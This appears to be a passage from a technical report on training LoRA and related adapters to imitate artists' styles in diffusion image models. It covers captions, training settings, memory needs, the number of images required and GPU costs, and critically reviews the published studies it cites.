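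**Captions.** Each picture has a text file that describes its contents but not its style. The caption for a picture of a scorpion covers the pose, the pincers, the segmented tail and the rock, but not the painterly brushstrokes, the red highlight or the solid black background. Ordinary words account for the subject, as they do in the training prompts Ahn and colleagues wrote for textual inversion, so the style is left to the new weights. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, gives the same rule, with an exception for variations the user wants to control separately later.

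*Virtual Urbanism* (Glinskaya, 2026) offers some indirect support for neutral captions. Glinskaya trained nine LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on photographs of nine areas of Tokyo, with hand-written captions that contained no style labels. Thirty-six Tokyo residents then watched videos made with these LoRAs and matched 81% of them to the right area, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Glinskaya had kept landmarks and signs out of the videos, so the LoRAs had evidently picked up a characteristic look that no caption named. However, they were trained on city areas rather than an artist's work, and Glinskaya didn't try other captions for comparison.

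Every caption begins with the same invented trigger word, in this case GFX_IMPR5N. Batifol advises against real words because their existing meanings interfere, the same reason Ruiz and colleagues gave.

**Rank.** The example uses a large network, with a file of about 500 MB, to capture fine texture and relationships between colours. The company suggests a smaller network for flat graphics such as logos. A typical LoRA is 10 to 200 MB, according to the company's general guide.

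The **learning rate** sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The example lowers it from a default of 0.0001 to 0.000095, which the company says preserved the broken, sketchy lines. The company recommends a higher rate if the loss falls slowly and a lower one if the loss swings up and down. LoRA generally tolerates higher rates than full fine-tuning does. Ruiz and colleagues used 0.000005 for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion, a twentieth of the example's default. Glinskaya trained LoRAs at 0.00002.

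Black Forest Labs trained for up to 6,000 steps and compared versions saved along the way. It chose the one from step 1,500 because later versions became too realistic and lost their loose brushwork. It suggests 7,000 steps for photographic styles.

Users normally generate images with each saved version from the same few prompts and pick the version they like best. They can't rely on the training loss alone, because it may keep falling while the model memorises the training pictures.

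### What goes wrong

The most common failure is overfitting. The LoRAs that Liu and colleagues trained on 15 paintings each contain 5,984,256 numbers, while the latents of 15 pictures at 512 by 512 pixels contain 245,760, so each LoRA has more than enough room to memorise its training set. Ruiz and colleagues also saw overfitting in DreamBooth, especially when a prompt resembled the setting of the original photographs. Training for fewer steps, lowering the learning rate, using an earlier saved version or training on more varied pictures may help.

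A model can also copy content without reproducing whole pictures. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (Duan and Chen, 2026) describes how a reference picture of a cat can make dogs look like cats, and how a portrait can put the sitter's identity into unrelated scenes. LoRA and textual inversion share this weakness because they use the same loss. Duan and Chen reduced the problem by training on pictures that share a style but show different things. A user with one artist's portfolio may not have such varied pictures. If an illustrator paints almost nothing but dragons, the pictures alone can't show which features belong to the style and which to dragons, so the captions have to make that distinction.

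Styles also appear in pictures whose prompts don't mention them. Leaving out the trigger word doesn't turn the style off, because the added weights affect every picture the model draws while the LoRA is loaded. And if every training caption contains the trigger word, the model never gets an example of what to draw without it.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, dealt with this by adding a second loss to the usual one:

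L_content = ‖ε_θ+θ′(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here θ′ stands for the LoRA's weights, and c comes from a caption without the style phrase. The term penalises any difference between the adapted model's noise estimate and the original model's for such captions. Ren and colleagues gave it a weight of 50. It serves the same purpose as DreamBooth's second term, but compares the two models' outputs directly and doesn't need a thousand extra pictures.

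Leaking matters less to someone who only wants to imitate an artist. They load the LoRA to get the style and can remove it afterwards. The base model stays intact, whereas after full fine-tuning the user has the original model only if they kept a copy.

### Which layers learn the style

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL contains several kinds of layers that LoRA can adapt. Cross-attention layers bring in the prompt, self-attention layers relate different parts of the picture to one another, and feedforward layers process each spot separately. Many training programs adapt only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues did for language models.

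Liu and colleagues trained 30 LoRAs at rank 16 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of 140 historical artists, then tested whether the LoRAs could be grouped by artist from their weights alone. On a scale where zero means chance and 100% means perfect grouping, the feedforward layers scored 96.5%, self-attention 94.8% and cross-attention only 67.3%.

Textual inversion can influence the picture only through cross-attention, so this result fits the limits of that method described earlier. It also suggests that programs that adapt only attention may leave out useful layers. But part of the gap could come from the set-up, because each LoRA had its own random trigger word, which may have made the cross-attention weights differ even for the same artist. And Liu and colleagues measured how well the weights identify an artist, not how well the pictures imitate one. A smaller test on SDXL produced the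 same grouping by artist.

The newer open models replace the U-Net with a transformer. In FLUX.1, pieces of the prompt and the picture pass through the same attention operation, so there is no separate cross-attention to adapt. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes a training run on the style of Alphonse Mucha, the Czech art nouveau painter. The run adapts only attention matrices, at rank 4, and leaves both text encoders frozen. The formula gives 24,576 trained numbers for each 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, or 4,669,440 across the 190 adapted matrices. That is 0.04% of the model's 11.9 billion parameters, and fewer than Liu and colleagues trained on a much smaller model.

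After 700 steps, the pictures had Mucha's ornament and colours, by Hugging Face's own judgement. However, the run is weak evidence of how well LoRA can add a style that the base model lacks. Mucha is famous, and the trigger phrase was "alphonse mucha style" rather than an invented word, so the LoRA may have strengthened a style already present in the model.

### Memory and quantised weights

With bigger denoisers, the frozen weights become the main use of memory. The table gives the least memory each approach needs, calculated from the number of parameters. The full fine-tuning column includes weights, gradients and Adam's averages, all at 16 bits. The other two columns include only the frozen weights, because the LoRA adds so little. Actual runs need more memory because they also store intermediate results.

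| Base model | Denoiser parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 0.865 billion | 6.9 GB | 1.7 GB | 0.4 GB |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 21 GB | 5.2 GB | 1.3 GB |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 4 billion | 32 GB | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 9 billion | 72 GB | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| FLUX.1-dev | 11.9 billion | 95 GB | 24 GB | 6 GB |
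| FLUX.2 dev | 32 billion | 256 GB | 64 GB | 16 GB |

The last column depends on quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the program groups the weights into blocks, gives each block its own scale, and converts the weights back to higher precision when it needs them. Such coarse weights would be very hard to train directly, because most adjustments are much smaller than the gap between neighbouring values and would be lost in rounding. QLoRA avoids this problem by combining quantisation with LoRA. It keeps the coarse weights fixed and trains only the small matrices A and B, which stay at 16 bits or more.

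For the Mucha run, Hugging Face reports about 9 GB of memory with 4-bit weights and 26 GB with ordinary LoRA, and estimates about 120 GB for full fine-tuning. The company ran its demonstration on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB, so the 26 GB can't all have fitted in the card's own memory. The program also saved memory by computing the text encoders' output and the latents once, before training, and then removing the parts of the model that produced them. An 8-bit version of Adam cut the memory for its averages by about three quarters. Another option discards some intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, which makes training slower.

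Hugging Face saw little or no loss of quality when it used 4-bit weights for another model, HiDream, and memory use fell from about 60 GB to 37 GB. It gives no style score to support the claim about quality.

Consumer graphics cards have therefore remained sufficient as models have grown. Early LoRA training for Stable Diffusion ran on cards such as the RTX 2080 Ti, which has 11 GB of memory. In 2026, Black Forest Labs lists a minimum of 12 GB for FLUX.2 klein 4B and 22 GB for the 9B version. Batifol, who works for the company, says only that a 4B run fits in 24 GB. The 12 GB figure presumably assumes some of the memory savings in the company's training example, such as 8-bit weights and smaller training images.

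The largest open models are harder to fit in memory. FLUX.2 dev has a 24-billion-parameter text encoder in addition to its denoiser, according to RunComfy's *AI Toolkit LoRA Training Guides*. At 16 bits, the two together need 112 GB. Even if a user encodes the prompts in advance and removes the encoder, the denoiser's weights alone need 16 GB at 4 bits.

### Why a LoRA fits only one family of models

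A LoRA file contains changes to particular matrices, and another model may not have matrices of the same shape. Stable Diffusion 1.5, version 2 and SDXL use text vectors of different lengths. In the layers that turn these vectors into keys and values, a LoRA made for one version therefore has the wrong number of columns in A for the others. A transformer such as FLUX has different layers altogether.

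Even if the matrix shapes matched, a LoRA wouldn't carry over to a network trained from scratch, because the rows of A respond to patterns in the numbers inside the original network. A new network represents edges, colours and objects by different combinations of numbers, even if its design is identical. The rows of A would respond to arbitrary features, and the columns of B would add arbitrary changes. In FLUX.2, the latents are also new, because Black Forest Labs retrained the latent space from scratch, as it announced at the release (Black Forest Labs, 2025).

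The restriction applies within FLUX.2 klein as well. Civitai's *Flux 2 Klein LoRA training* matches each LoRA to the model size it was trained on, 4B or 9B. RunComfy's *FLUX.2 Klein 4B & 9B LoRA Training with Ostris AI Toolkit* warns that a LoRA trained on one does not work on the other. Duan and Chen's program predicts a LoRA directly from reference pictures, and because of the same restriction, they had to train a separate predictor for each of their three base models.

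LoRAs carry over between closely related models. FLUX.2 klein comes in a base version, which takes 50 steps to draw a picture, and a distilled version, which was trained to do it in four. Batifol recommends training on the base version and then using the LoRA on the distilled one, where the company's tests usually gave even better results. By the same logic, a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 2.0 should load in 2.1 and probably still work, because 2.1 has the same design and started from 2.0's weights. The more a derived model differs from the original, the less reliably the LoRA works.

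Each new family of base models therefore requires a new training run for every style. Hugging Face's *333flux-klein* page, for example, offers a style LoRA that its maker retrained to move it from FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.2 klein 4B, though the page calls this a "conversion". The old weights were no use for the retraining. A user who still has the pictures and captions from an earlier run can reuse them, and mainly has to choose new settings and run the training program again.

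## How many images are needed

A base model usually learns to imitate an artist by name only if its pretraining data contain a few hundred of the artist's pictures. A user who adds the style afterwards typically trains on 3 to 50 pictures. An artist with only 40 pictures online can therefore still be imitated. The base model probably hasn't learned the artist's name, but 40 pictures are plenty to train a LoRA.

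### Images in the pretraining data

The direct way to measure the imitation threshold would be to pretrain one model many times, each time with a different number of pictures by the same artist. In *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025, first released in 2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimate that even an economical version of this experiment would cost about $10 million. They instead compared different artists within the same trained model.

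1. They chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists. Some have no pictures in the training data, while Vincent van Gogh has about 213,000.
2. They searched LAION's captions for each artist's name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching pictures. They then discarded pictures that weren't art and pictures that didn't resemble the artist's known works on WikiArt. This step matters because captions are unreliable. Across the artists and celebrities in the study, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions named someone actually showed that person's face or style.
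3. They generated 1,000 pictures per artist from five prompts, such as "a painting in the style of X". The Contrastive Style Descriptor, a network that turns a picture into a vector describing its style, then compared these with the artist's real work. The result is the CSD score, which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. Each artist's score is the average likeness to the ten training pictures that the generated ones most resembled.
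4. They sorted the artists by number of pictures and used a standard algorithm, PELT, to find where the average score changes abruptly. The first such change is the imitation threshold.

In Stable Diffusion 1.1, classical artists with almost no pictures in the data score about 0.2, presumably because any two paintings have something in common. To check the result, Verma and colleagues asked an art expert to rate imitations of 20 styles, half of them below the threshold. The expert's ratings matched the threshold's prediction for 19 of the 20 styles.

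The final thresholds differ a good deal from those of 2024:

| Model | Classical, 2024 | Modern, 2024 | Classical, final | Modern, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 112 | 198 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 330 | 292 |
| Older latent diffusion model | – | – | 416 | 412 |

The round figure for version 2.1 is now about 300 images rather than 200, and classical artists now need more images than modern ones, the reverse of the earlier result. Two changes of method could explain these differences. In 2024, Verma and colleagues compared the generated pictures with all of an artist's training pictures and calculated each threshold once. For the final version, they compared them with only the closest ten and averaged each threshold over 1,000 random subsets of the artists.

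The final figures look more exact than they are because their standard errors are only 1 to 4 images. Those errors describe the average of the 1,000 calculations. Individual results varied by about 56 images either way for classical artists in version 1.1, and by roughly 100 in version 2.1 if the same arithmetic applies, so the method supports little more precision than "a few hundred" images.

### What the threshold assumes

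The method assumes that artists are interchangeable, so if an artist with 100 pictures scores low and another with 500 scores high, it attributes the difference to the number of pictures. Verma and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing artists whose counts differed by fewer than ten, and found an average difference in score of −0.0088 for classical artists and −0.0013 for modern ones. But these averages are negative, which indicates that they combine positive and negative differences, so large differences in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

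They also assume that other artists' pictures don't affect the score, which is doubtful for styles. Their own classifier couldn't distinguish the Japanese printmaker Kitagawa Utamaro from Tsukioka Yoshitoshi. If a model was trained on thousands of prints by one of them, it may need very few by the other.

The third assumption, that every picture helps equally, fails in some of the exceptions the study reports. The celebrity Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training pictures, well above the threshold for faces, but the model imitates Cobb's face badly, probably because only six of the pictures show Cobb alone. Searching by name can also miss pictures. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 pictures under that full name and 15,850 under the surname alone, so a search for the full name makes it look as if the model learned to imitate Mossa from very few pictures.

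For these reasons the threshold describes art styles as a group. Verma and colleagues say it can't give the number for a particular artist, so illustrators can't reliably judge their own case by counting their images in LAION.

### Why version 2.1 needs more

Verma and colleagues attribute version 2.1's higher thresholds to its text encoder, but their test on politicians' faces can't separate the encoder's effect from that of the training data.

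The older latent diffusion model, which has neither CLIP nor OpenCLIP, has the highest thresholds of all. That also fits the idea that a good text encoder reduces the number of pictures needed, although Verma and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's smaller training set of 400 million pictures.

Another possible explanation for version 2.1 is that the study counted works by each artist that the denoiser was not trained on. The study lists all 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B as that model's training data, but Stability AI filtered the collection before training the denoiser. If the counts include pictures that the filters removed, the true threshold is lower. For classical artists, the gap between versions 1.5 and 2.1 may need little explanation, because it is 28 images, far less than the variation between subsets of artists.

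### Images for a training run

Adding a style afterwards takes far fewer pictures. Gal and colleagues used 3 to 5 for textual inversion, and Liu and colleagues trained each of their LoRAs on 15 paintings. Ren and colleagues used 9 to 50 paintings per artist in their LoRA experiments, averaging about 22. The fine-tuning runs in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* used 18 pictures per artist, Black Forest Labs' example used 27, and another fine-tuning run used 32. The hobbyists who made textual inversion styles for version 2.0 used as many as 106.

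Most of these numbers are what people chose to use, so they show how many pictures were enough for them, but a smaller set might have worked too. They also don't show that textual inversion needs fewer pictures than LoRA. The hobbyists' larger sets suggest that users of textual inversion welcomed more pictures when they had them.

### Why so few are enough

A training run uses each picture many times. The 18-picture runs lasted 2,000 steps with four pictures per step, which makes 8,000 presentations, or about 444 per picture. Gal and colleagues' runs used each picture at least 4,000 times.

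The noise and time step change each time the model trains on a painting, so the denoiser sometimes has to recover the whole composition from near-total noise and sometimes only the final details of the brushwork. One painting therefore provides training at every level of detail, but only for one composition and subject.

The training run also has no competing material. Suppose the data contain N pictures, of which n are by the artist. The average loss is then

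L = (n/N) · L_artist + (1 − n/N) · L_rest

where L_artist is the average loss on the artist's pictures and L_rest is the average on all the others. With 300 pictures in a collection of 5.85 billion, the artist's share of the loss is about 1 in 20 million. Almost every adjustment to the weights serves other pictures, and some will undo part of what the model has learned about this artist. In an ordinary style run, n equals N, so every adjustment serves the style.

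Starting from a pretrained model also reduces the number of images needed. The model can already draw people, buildings and weather, and has usually learned a good deal about painting, so training only has to change how it renders these subjects.

An experiment by Verma and colleagues suggests that this existing knowledge isn't enough by itself. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already fully trained, the faces of ten politicians who became well known only after its training data were collected. For each politician, they mixed between 50 and 800 photographs with random LAION pictures to make a set of 10,000, and trained the model on that set once.

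| Photographs of the politician | Average likeness |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 600 | 0.32 |
| 800 | 0.34 |

The model needed about 250 photographs to reach 0.26, the average score of politicians above the pretraining threshold. So fine-tuning can require hundreds of pictures too, if the model sees each one only once and most of the set shows something else. Ordinary style runs repeat each image and use a training set that shows only the target style. The experiment didn't vary the number of repetitions, so it can't show how much each of these differences contributes. Faces may also behave differently from styles.

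Verma and colleagues use the experiment as evidence that their thresholds are accurate, because 250 is close to the 234 they had estimated for politicians in version 1.4. But the 234 comes from the paper's 2024 version. The final table gives 284 for version 1.1 and 302 for version 1.5, so the agreement is looser than the paper claims.

### Why the two counts don't compare directly

On version 2.1, the threshold for modern artists is 292 pictures, and the fine-tuning runs on the same model used 18. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that fine-tuning needs a sixteenth as many pictures.

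The 292 are image files whose captions contain the artist's name. Some captions will be poor, and several files may show the same painting. The 18 are distinct works that someone picked by hand and captioned for the purpose.

The standard of success differs too. The threshold marks where imitation starts to improve across a group of artists, though it may not yet be good. People who fine-tune a model usually judge the result by eye or in a user survey. Studies that use the CSD score may also apply it differently. Ren and colleagues compared each generated picture with all the paintings in the artist's set, whereas Verma and colleagues used only the ten closest, which gives higher scores for the same pictures.

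Training on 18 pictures can show the model an artist's work more times than pretraining on 300 pictures does. The 18-picture runs showed it 8,000 times, and pretraining would reach that total only if the model went through its data about 27 times.

A fair test would take artists whom version 2.1 can't imitate by name, train on 5, 10, 20 and 50 of their pictures for the same number of steps, and score the results exactly as Verma and colleagues scored theirs. None of the studies discussed here did this. The evidence does support the rougher conclusion that people regularly add styles with far fewer pictures than the model would have needed in pretraining.

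### Training on a single image

Ahn and colleagues' comparison showed that several methods can learn from one picture, but the training loss doesn't separate style from content, so the result often copies both. If the only example is a purple dog with a thick outline on a flat background, nothing in it shows whether the color, outline, background or pose is part of the style.

In *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair*, Jones, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary SDXL LoRA on one stylised picture for 500 steps. The LoRA changed the subjects, poses and colours of new pictures to match the training picture. The copying was worst when the new prompt resembled the training prompt, for example when a model trained on one portrait was used to generate another.

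Their own method, Pair Customization, needs two pictures with the same layout, one plain and one in the artist's style. A comparison of the two shows what the artist changed. The program trains two LoRAs, one for content and one for style, with a separate loss for each:

L_content = E ‖ε − ε_θ+C(z_t, t, c)‖²

L_style = E ‖ε − ε_θ+C+S(z′_t, t, c′)‖²

- C and S are the weights of the content LoRA and the style LoRA, and θ stands for the base model's weights.
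- z_t is the noisy latent of the plain picture, and c comes from a caption with a rare token that stands for its content.
- z′_t is the noisy latent of the stylised picture, and c′ comes from the same caption with a phrase such as "in digital art style" added.

The first loss trains the content LoRA to reproduce the plain picture. The second loss trains only S, with both LoRAs applied. The content LoRA already accounts for the dog and its pose, so S can reduce the second loss mainly by learning how the two pictures differ. The user then discards the content LoRA and keeps S.

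Jones and colleagues also fixed matrix A in both LoRAs before training, with the rows of the content LoRA's A perpendicular to the rows of the style LoRA's A, and trained only B. The two LoRAs therefore respond to different patterns, which reduced visual faults in practice.

The second safeguard applies when the model draws a picture. The program takes the base model's usual noise estimate and adds

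λ · [ε_θ+S(z_t, t, c′) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)]

where z_t is now the unfinished new picture, c and c′ come from its prompt without and with the style phrase, and λ sets the strength of the style. At λ = 0 the result is the base model's own picture. For the first 10 of the 50 drawing steps, the program leaves the style out altogether, so the layout takes shape before the style can disturb it.

Pair Customization trains for 250 steps on the plain picture and another 500 on both pictures, which takes about 15 minutes on one A5000 GPU. In a survey with 400 responses per comparison, people preferred it to each competing method at least 60% of the time. However, it sometimes changed a pose or background, or added a beard to a person.

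The survey comparison somewhat favours Pair Customization, which had two pictures to learn from while the ordinary LoRA had one. Jones and colleagues also made most of the test pairs by running generated pictures through cartoon filters and similar tools, and showed only a few examples with pairs by real artists. The method is harder to use without the artist's help, because portfolios seldom include a plain version of the scene in a finished picture. Someone with 15 finished pictures will usually find it easier to train an ordinary LoRA on all of them.

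### More pictures, or better ones

In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, methods that train weights separated style from content better with five pictures than with one. Beyond five, each new picture probably adds less, because the common features are already clear and the new picture mostly contributes another subject.

The gains from adding photographs appear to shrink in the politicians' scores. The first 250 photographs brought the score to 0.26, and the next 550 added only 0.08. But in that experiment more photographs also meant more presentations, so we can't tell from the scores what extra variety would do in a run of fixed length. In a run of 2,000 steps with four pictures per step, doubling the set from 18 pictures to 36 would halve the number of times each is presented, to about 222. That should make memorisation less likely, but the model would also train less on each picture.

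The choice of pictures matters more in a small set. Verma and colleagues randomly selected 400 photographs of a politician 20 times, trained a model on each selection and got similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. They concluded that most images contribute equally. But a few odd photographs have little effect in a set of 400, while a single stray sketch in a set of 18 is more than 5% of the training images.

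Many artists also work in several styles. If a training set mixes an illustrator's loose ink drawings with polished book covers under one trigger word, the LoRA may blend the two styles or produce only one. Something similar happens with faces. The training pictures of Samuel L. Jackson show him at various ages, with and without hair or a beard, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 nearly always draws him as a bald, middle-aged man.

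This is why careful experimenters choose their pictures by hand. The 18-picture runs used pictures in one consistent style per artist, and Ren and colleagues looked for consistent colour, brushwork and content. However, if the content is consistent, the LoRA may learn the subject as part of the style. For most purposes, the best set shows many different subjects in one style, and a productive illustrator's portfolio will often contain enough such pictures.

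### Finding the pictures

Collecting 20 or 30 pictures by a working artist is rarely difficult. Illustrators publish their work for clients to see, usually under their own names and at a good size, on a personal website or a portfolio site such as ArtStation. For the fine-tuning runs on 18 pictures, the researchers found all five of their living artists on ArtStation. For historical artists they used WikiArt, which already sorts paintings by artist.

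An illustrator who publishes one finished picture a month has 24 after two years. That is more than most of the training runs above used, but less than a tenth of the threshold for modern artists in version 2.1. A base model may never be able to reproduce the illustrator's style from their name alone, but anyone can download a complete training set from their portfolio in a few minutes.

Artists could publish less, or only small or watermarked versions, but then clients would see less of their work too. Tools that alter pictures before publication to protect them have not proved reliable.

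## GPU time and money for one style

Once someone has the pictures, the main remaining expense is processor time. On most open models, training one style on a rented GPU costs between a few cents and two dollars. Users can estimate the cost in advance:

cost = steps × seconds per step ÷ 3,600 × hourly price

The user chooses the number of steps. The seconds per step depend on the base model, the GPU and the training settings. The hourly price is what a cloud company charges for that GPU. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

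### Prices and speeds

Hivenet, a company that rents out GPUs, recorded the prices of its competitor Runpod on 20 August 2026:

| GPU | Memory | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | $0.27 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.74 |
| A100 PCIe | 80 GB | $1.39 |
| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | $2.89 |

Runpod also advertises the A5000 from $0.27 an hour and bills by the second, so a 20-minute run costs a third of the hourly price. The estimates below use these prices and leave out storage, model download time, and failed runs.

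Speeds are harder to compare because the amount of work in a step can vary widely. A training program may process several pictures before it adjusts the weights, either together (the batch size) or one after another (gradient accumulation). Larger pictures also take longer. A 768 by 768 picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 512 by 512 one, and the time rises at least in proportion.

Hugging Face trained a Mucha LoRA for FLUX.1-dev twice, each time for 700 steps. Training took about 41 minutes on an RTX 4090 and about 20 minutes on an H100. However, the 4090 run processed four pictures per step and the H100 run only one, so the 4090 took 0.88 seconds per picture and the H100 took 1.7. The software probably explains why the H100 was slower per picture. The two runs used different scripts, and only the 4090 run was set to compute the latents in advance.

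### A LoRA on Stable Diffusion 2.1

Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 2.1 should take about 0.9 seconds per step on a T4, an older data-centre GPU. The blogger minimaxir trained one on version 1.4 at that speed, completing 6,000 steps in about 1.5 hours. Version 2.1 should run at about the same speed because, according to Stability AI, version 2.0's U-Net has as many parameters as version 1.5's. LoRA should take roughly as long per step, since both methods run the whole U-Net at every step.

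An A5000 is faster than a T4, so 0.9 seconds is a cautious figure for it. For 2,000 steps at 512 by 512 pixels, with one picture per step:

2,000 × 0.9 ÷ 3,600 × $0.27 = $0.135

That takes half an hour and costs about 14 cents. For comparison, Jones and colleagues' SDXL runs, with a denoiser three times the size, took about 15 minutes for 750 steps on an A5000, or 1.2 seconds per step. Even at that speed, 2,000 steps would cost 18 cents.

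Larger pictures and larger batches raise the cost:

| Picture size | Pictures per step | Seconds per step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.14 |
| 768 × 768 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | $0.30 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | $0.54 |
| 768 × 768 | 4 | 8.1 | 4.5 | $1.22 |

The estimates in the rows with four pictures per step are probably too high. They were calculated as if time grows in proportion to batch size, but a GPU often processes a batch more efficiently than the same pictures one by one. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* used the same number of steps and pictures per step as those rows for its 18-picture runs, so a LoRA user would spend roughly 50 cents to a dollar to show the model each picture that often.

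### LoRAs on the models of 2025 and 2026

For FLUX.2 klein 4B there is a direct measurement. The training guide in Hugging Face's *FLUX.2 klein 4B* gives 30 to 40 minutes for 1,800 steps on an RTX 4090, or 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per step. Taking the middle of that range:

1,800 × 1.17 ÷ 3,600 × $0.74 = $0.43

The guide puts the cost at about $0.50. Batifol gives the same cost but a running time of about an hour, which would cost $0.74 at the August price. Batifol may have found a cheaper GPU, or included setup in the hour but not in the price. AWS's *FLUX.2 Klein LoRA fine-tuning and image generation* gives a training time of 15 to 45 minutes. Black Forest Labs gives one to three hours on consumer GPUs, which would cost $0.74 to $2.22 on a rented 4090.

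Most style LoRAs look best between steps 750 and 1,500, according to the Hugging Face guide. Users have to train past the best version to identify it, so they pay for some steps they don't use. Black Forest Labs recommends 1,200 to 2,000 steps for sets of 20 to 40 pictures and 2,000 to 3,000 steps for sets of 50 or more. The 6,000 steps in the company's example would have cost $1.44 on the 4B model at the speed above.

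The largest open models cost more, because they need more computation per step and a GPU with more memory. A rough estimate for FLUX.2 dev, with its 32 billion parameters, can start from the H100 run on FLUX.1-dev. That run took 1.7 seconds per picture at 512 by 768 pixels. FLUX.2 dev has 2.7 times as many parameters, which suggests 4.6 seconds:

1,500 × 4.6 ÷ 3,600 × $2.89 = $5.54

At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same calculation gives about $15. Both figures could be far off. The H100 run was slow for such a powerful GPU, so a more efficient program might cut the cost a lot. But Hugging Face used the SXM version of the H100, which usually rents for more than the PCIe version in the price list.

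Someone who already owns a suitable card pays only for electricity. An RTX 4090 draws up to about 450 watts, so a 40-minute run uses at most 0.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. Google Colab also offers a free T4 GPU. Hugging Face expects the 700-step Mucha run to take around four hours there, but warns that such a long session might exceed the usage limits.

### Documented runs

The table lists training runs with published figures. A dash marks a missing figure, and an asterisk marks a cost calculated from the August 2026 prices. Four of the runs taught the model an object, a person or a place instead of an artistic style. They are still useful for estimating costs because the computation is the same whatever the pictures show.

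| Target | Base model and method | Images | Steps | GPU | Hours | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film character (object, not a style) | Stable Diffusion 1.4, textual inversion | 5 | 6,000 | T4 | 1.5 | $0.21 | minimaxir |
| The author's face (person, not a style) | Stable Diffusion 1, DreamBooth | 30 | – | Colab Pro | 0.33 | $0.40 | Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion* |
| Hollie Mengert's illustrations | Stable Diffusion 1, DreamBooth | 32 | – | Rented on Vast.ai | 2.5 | Under $2 | Baio |
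| One artist's style | Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuning | 18 | 2,000 | – | – | – | *Adversarial Perturbations* |
| An area of Tokyo (place, not a style) | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA | 60–66 | – | RTX 3080 | 4 | $1.08* | Glinskaya |
| Style from a pair of pictures | SDXL, two LoRAs | 2 | 750 | A5000 | 0.25 | $0.07* | Jones and colleagues |
| Alphonse Mucha's style | FLUX.1-dev, LoRA, 4-bit weights | – | 700 | RTX 4090 | 0.68 | $0.51* | Hugging Face |
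| Alphonse Mucha's style | FLUX.1-dev, LoRA, 8-bit training | – | 700 | H100 | 0.33 | $0.96* | Hugging Face |
| A toy and a GPU (objects, not a style) | FLUX.1-dev, DreamBooth with LoRA | – | – | DGX Spark | 1–2 | – | NVIDIA |
| A style of the user's choice | FLUX.2 klein 4B, LoRA | 15–40 | 1,800 | RTX 4090 | 0.5–0.67 | $0.50 | Hugging Face |

minimaxir's film character is an early design of Sonic the Hedgehog that audiences disliked so much that the studio replaced it. The low price came from a spot instance, a GPU that the cloud company rents out cheaply but can take back at any moment. It cost 14 cents an hour. The file history in Hugging Face's *ugly-sonic* (2022) also shows how quickly a user could respond to a new base model. minimaxir uploaded a version for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 26 November 2022, two days after the release.

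Baio had first prompted Stable Diffusion with his own name, but there were too few photographs of him online for the model to reproduce his face. He then used 30 cropped photographs, a YouTube tutorial and a ready-made notebook, and the whole process took about 20 minutes. He paid the 40 cents for a faster GPU, and said the free one would have taken two to three times as long.

Glinskaya's four hours look slow beside the others, but the program almost certainly repeated each photograph many times per epoch. The paper doesn't give the number of steps, though its mention of a "repeat count" suggests this. Each run used 60 to 66 photographs for 12 epochs with a batch size of 2. Without repeats, that would be fewer than 400 steps of more than 36 seconds each, which is hard to believe on an RTX 3080. The price in the table for Glinskaya's run assumes a rented A5000, a card of the same generation.

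Costs haven't risen much in four years. A FLUX.2 klein 4B run costs about as much as Baio's did in 2022, though its denoiser is more than four times the size. The cheapest runs on new models are shorter. The company fal, which hosts image models, published a comparison for *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* in which one striped style took 5 pictures and 100 steps on each of eight models, including FLUX.2 dev, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512. On FLUX.2 klein 4B, 100 steps would take about two minutes on an RTX 4090 and cost 2 cents. These are quick trials, and the collection's creator invites others to train its styles further with more pictures and steps.

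### Paying a website to do the training

Some websites do the training for a fixed price. The user uploads the pictures and gets back a LoRA file.

Civitai charges in Buzz, its own currency, and publishes its formula for FLUX.2 klein:

price = steps × rate + epochs × 10

The rate per step is 0.20 Buzz for the 4B model and 0.45 for the 9B model. A default run of 2,000 steps and 10 epochs costs 500 Buzz on 4B and 1,000 on 9B. Shorter runs save little, because the price never falls below 80% of the default. A 1,000-step run on 4B costs 400 Buzz, though the pricing formula would give 300 without this minimum.

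Civitai charges 500 Buzz for a default training run on Stable Diffusion 1 or SDXL, and 2,000 for FLUX.1. Buzz has usually sold for about a dollar per thousand. If that rate still holds, training a style would cost about 50 cents on the older models and about $2 on FLUX.1.

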